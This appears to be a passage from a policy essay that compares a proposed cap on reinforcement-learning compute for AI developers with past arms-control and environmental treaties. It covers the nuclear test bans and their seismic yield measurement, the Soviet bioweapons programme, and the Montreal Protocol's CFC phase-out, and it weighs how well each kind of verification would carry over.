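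The Soviet Union thought the inspectors for a nuclear test ban would be spies. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* reports that in August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections and the Soviets offered three, an offer they withdrew in 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

The United States and Britain had already suggested a way around the problem in August 1962, when, as the IAEA recounts, they offered the Soviets either a complete ban with inspections or a ban without inspections that still allowed underground tests. The three countries agreed on the second option in their *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963). It prohibits nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them.

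The treaty sharply reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. A similar AI agreement might limit the size of data centres, which satellites can see, but let companies use them for as much RL as they liked.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A Soviet negotiator recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that his delegation had left the limit to the two leaders, and that he had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

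The American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US proposal rose to 150 overnight because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least that much. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 mainly because it would interfere little with the US weapons programme.

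The limit also took effect nearly two years after the signing. American weapons designers used the time to test warheads two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow, and they assumed the Soviets did the same. If developers announced an RL cap well in advance, they would have a similar reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

Two details of the agreement would be useful in an RL limit. In 1976 the countries closed a loophole by applying the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. An exemption for RL that improves safety might also need its own limit, to keep it from becoming a loophole. Because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, the countries also allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, in what negotiators called the "whoops" clause. AI developers have trained on models' reasoning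 by mistake, so an agreement that treated every accident as cheating would probably not last long.

Measuring the tests caused much more trouble. Monitors estimated an explosion's yield $q$ from the size $M$ of its seismic waves:

$$M = A + B\log q + b$$

$A$ and $B$ came from past tests of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The correction $b$ accounts for differences in the rock under each site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan produced stronger waves than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

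The US Air Force nevertheless began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. Its scientific advisers accepted in 1977 that its yield estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid missing violations. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the accusations came from a failure to account for geology. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best estimate of the correction, every Soviet test was consistent with a yield of 150 kilotons or less.

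Random errors made matters worse. Officials described their estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would therefore look like violations. But a cheat could not rely on the errors either. On a logarithmic scale they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\ln 2/1.96\approx 0.354$, so the chance that a 200-kiloton test would appear to be 150 or less is

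$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(150/200)}{0.354}\right)\approx 0.21$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests would all escape notice was only $0.21^3$, or about 1 per cent. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned in much the same way, and considered the measurements good enough because monitors would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests.

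Combining different kinds of seismic wave would have improved the estimates. With $Z$ independent methods, each accurate to a factor $K$, the combined factor is

$$F=K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so three methods accurate to a factor of two would together be accurate to about 1.5. Auditors of an RL limit could combine estimates from compute logs, electricity use and network traffic in the same way, as long as the estimates didn't share the same mistake. An error in the correction for geology would affect every Soviet test, and averaging more measurements would not remove it.

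The treaty required the two countries to exchange data on tests of known yield, which could have corrected that error, but only after they ratified it. The Senate delayed ratification partly because some senators doubted the measurements, so the countries did not exchange the data until 1988. AI developers could avoid this deadlock by running training jobs of known size for the auditors before a limit took effect.

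President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable about ten metres from the bomb. It needs advance notice and a carefully drilled hole, so it can't detect a secret test. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

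The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after the leaders signed it. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the technical doubts to delay it. Although Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a ban, the 1988 result fits their account. People who oppose an RL limit for commercial reasons could likewise use disputes about how to count FLOP to delay it.

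### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes in amounts that suit peaceful or protective work, such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory is violating the ban depends largely on what it intends to do with them. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, including Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat.

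The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many of them operated under the cover of civilian ministries or of Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Chas (2022) reports that the programme weaponised and mass-produced virulent smallpox.

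Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, defected in 1992 and gave further details.

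Pasechnik's account led American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev directly, according to The Guardian (2001). But waiting for an informant was a very slow substitute for inspections. If the secret network employed 5,000 people for the 14 years between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection, it produced one major informant per 70,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret RL project with 200 staff would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of producing one each year.

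An employee in California doesn't have to defect to speak to a journalist, so the true chance of exposure would be much higher. Even if it were 50 times higher, it would be only about 13 per cent in the project's first year, and a secret run might need just a few months. Whistleblower protections would help enforce an RL limit, but developers shouldn't rely on them as the main check.

The convention also shows why verification is hard to add later. From 1995 governments negotiated a system of declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose commercial and military secrets. Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none. The United States objected that the system would burden honest laboratories without reliably catching a determined cheat, since the same fermenter can switch between making vaccines and making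 weapons.

AI chips have the same problem, though inspectors could learn more from compute logs than from a fermenter. But the companies would have to agree to let inspectors see the logs at the start, while they still had something to gain from each other's agreement.

### Replacing CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and not very toxic. In the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol to reduce CFC production and consumption, and later tightened the schedule.

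| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989; 20 per cent cut from 1993; 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut from 1995; 85 per cent from 1997; complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut from 1994; complete phase-out by 1996 |
| Developing countries | Freeze in 1999; 50 per cent cut in 2005; 85 per cent in 2007; complete phase-out by 2010 |

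Allowances weighted each chemical by the damage it did to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so producers could choose which chemicals to cut first. An RL limit could likewise count a run in a well-tested environment at, say, half its actual FLOP. These weights would be harder to set, because chemists could measure how much ozone a substance destroyed, but nobody can yet measure how much danger a FLOP of RL creates.

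Producers began supporting limits when they saw a market for alternatives. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long opposed regulation. By 1986 it supported an international limit and thought it could produce substitutes in about five years if the market justified the investment. In 1988, after scientists published stronger evidence of ozone loss, it announced it would stop making CFCs. An international limit helped DuPont because customers wouldn't have paid more for substitutes while rivals still sold cheaper CFCs.

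No AI developer is known to have a comparable product ready to replace outcome-based RL. A company with unusually good pretrained models might still support a cap, since it would lose less than its rivals. Its support could help start an agreement, but rivals would suspect its motives.

The early substitutes included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damaged the ozone layer less but still enough that countries agreed to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to reduce them. If developers replaced some RL with larger pretrained models or distillation, they would likewise need to keep testing the replacements and extend the limit to any that turned out to be dangerous.

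### Trade, money and illegal foam

Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs and taken over the market. To prevent this, members banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, as UNEP's *Article 4* sets out. They later banned exports of these CFCs to non-members, and imports from them of some products that contained CFCs.

These restrictions became more effective as more countries joined. Suppose a country would gain $30 million a year by staying outside, but would lose $100 million of income if it could not trade the affected goods with anyone. If members account for a share $m$ of its trade, joining pays when

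$$100m>30$$

or once members account for more than 30 per cent. Each country that joined gave the rest a stronger reason to follow. An RL agreement could restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips, cloud computing or customers in member countries. But countries that produce or buy most of these things would need to belong from the beginning, and a developer with enough of its own chips and a large home market could ignore the restrictions.

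Poorer countries got more time to comply and help with the cost. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund, worth up to $240 million in its first three years, to pay the extra expense of switching factories and equipment. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Frontier developers hardly need such aid, but an agreement that also covered smaller companies could offer those companies tested training environments or access to safer models. This help might partly answer the complaint that a cap protects incumbents.

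The protocol has worked well. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 across most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018 researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production.

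Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had gone back to using the gas because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Scientists could detect the cheating without entering a factory because the gas spread through the air, but it still went on for about six years before they published the evidence. A secret RL run leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure.

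### Where an RL limit would fall

| Agreement | Detectability | Substitutes | Parties | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large ships were hard to hide, but extra tonnage was hard to measure | Cruisers, carriers and submarines could do part of the same work | Five, with three dominant | Moderate, because ships took years to build |
| Nuclear test bans | Good in the atmosphere; disputed underground | Underground tests, then smaller ones | Three at first in 1963; two in 1974 | Fairly small, because useful testing could continue |
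| Biological Weapons Convention | Very poor without inside information | Other weapons | Almost every country today | Potentially large, if secrecy held |
| Montreal Protocol | Good for total emissions; slower for individual factories | Good for most uses within about a decade | 24 countries and the European Community at first; now universal | Small for each producer |
| RL limit | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not | Partial, and unproven on long agent tasks | A handful of leading developers, mainly in two countries | Potentially very large |

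Without inspectors, violations of an RL limit would be hard to detect, making it closer to the biological weapons ban than to the other three agreements. Outsiders can find a large data centre, as they could a shipyard, but to check compliance they would need to see what its chips were doing. With reliable compute logs and embedded evaluators, the limit would be more like the 150-kiloton threshold. Auditors could estimate the size of declared RL runs with some error, but might still miss undeclared ones.

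AI developers have much weaker substitutes for RL than CFC producers had for their chemicals when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Those producers had specific chemicals to develop and could test whether each would cool a refrigerator. AI developers have several promising training methods, but none has matched outcome-based RL on long agent tasks. The naval treaty is a closer comparison, since cruisers could do some of a battleship's work but could not replace it in a major battle. A gradual schedule would give developers time to improve the alternatives, and they could tighten the limit as they did so, as countries did with CFCs.

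The strongest point in favour of an RL limit is that few parties would need to agree. The Washington Naval Treaty needed only five countries, and a similar number of companies could cover most frontier AI development today. That number would probably grow, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would let more companies train capable models. Members would therefore need a way to bring in newcomers, which the Montreal Protocol had and the naval treaty didn't.

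The comparison with these treaties is weakest on the gain from cheating. A foam factory that used illegal CFC-11 saved some money and did a small part of the total damage. A navy that secretly started a battleship would have waited years to use it. A developer could finish a secret RL run in months, sell the improved model without explaining how it was trained, and use the model to speed up its own research.

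Developers could reduce the temptation to cheat by setting a high limit. Near the top of the curve that Khatri and colleagues measured, extra RL adds almost nothing, so a company would have little reason to exceed a limit set there. But it would also give up very little by complying, much as the United States did when it accepted a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. A limit low enough to change how models behave would make cheating more valuable, so it would need much better inspections.
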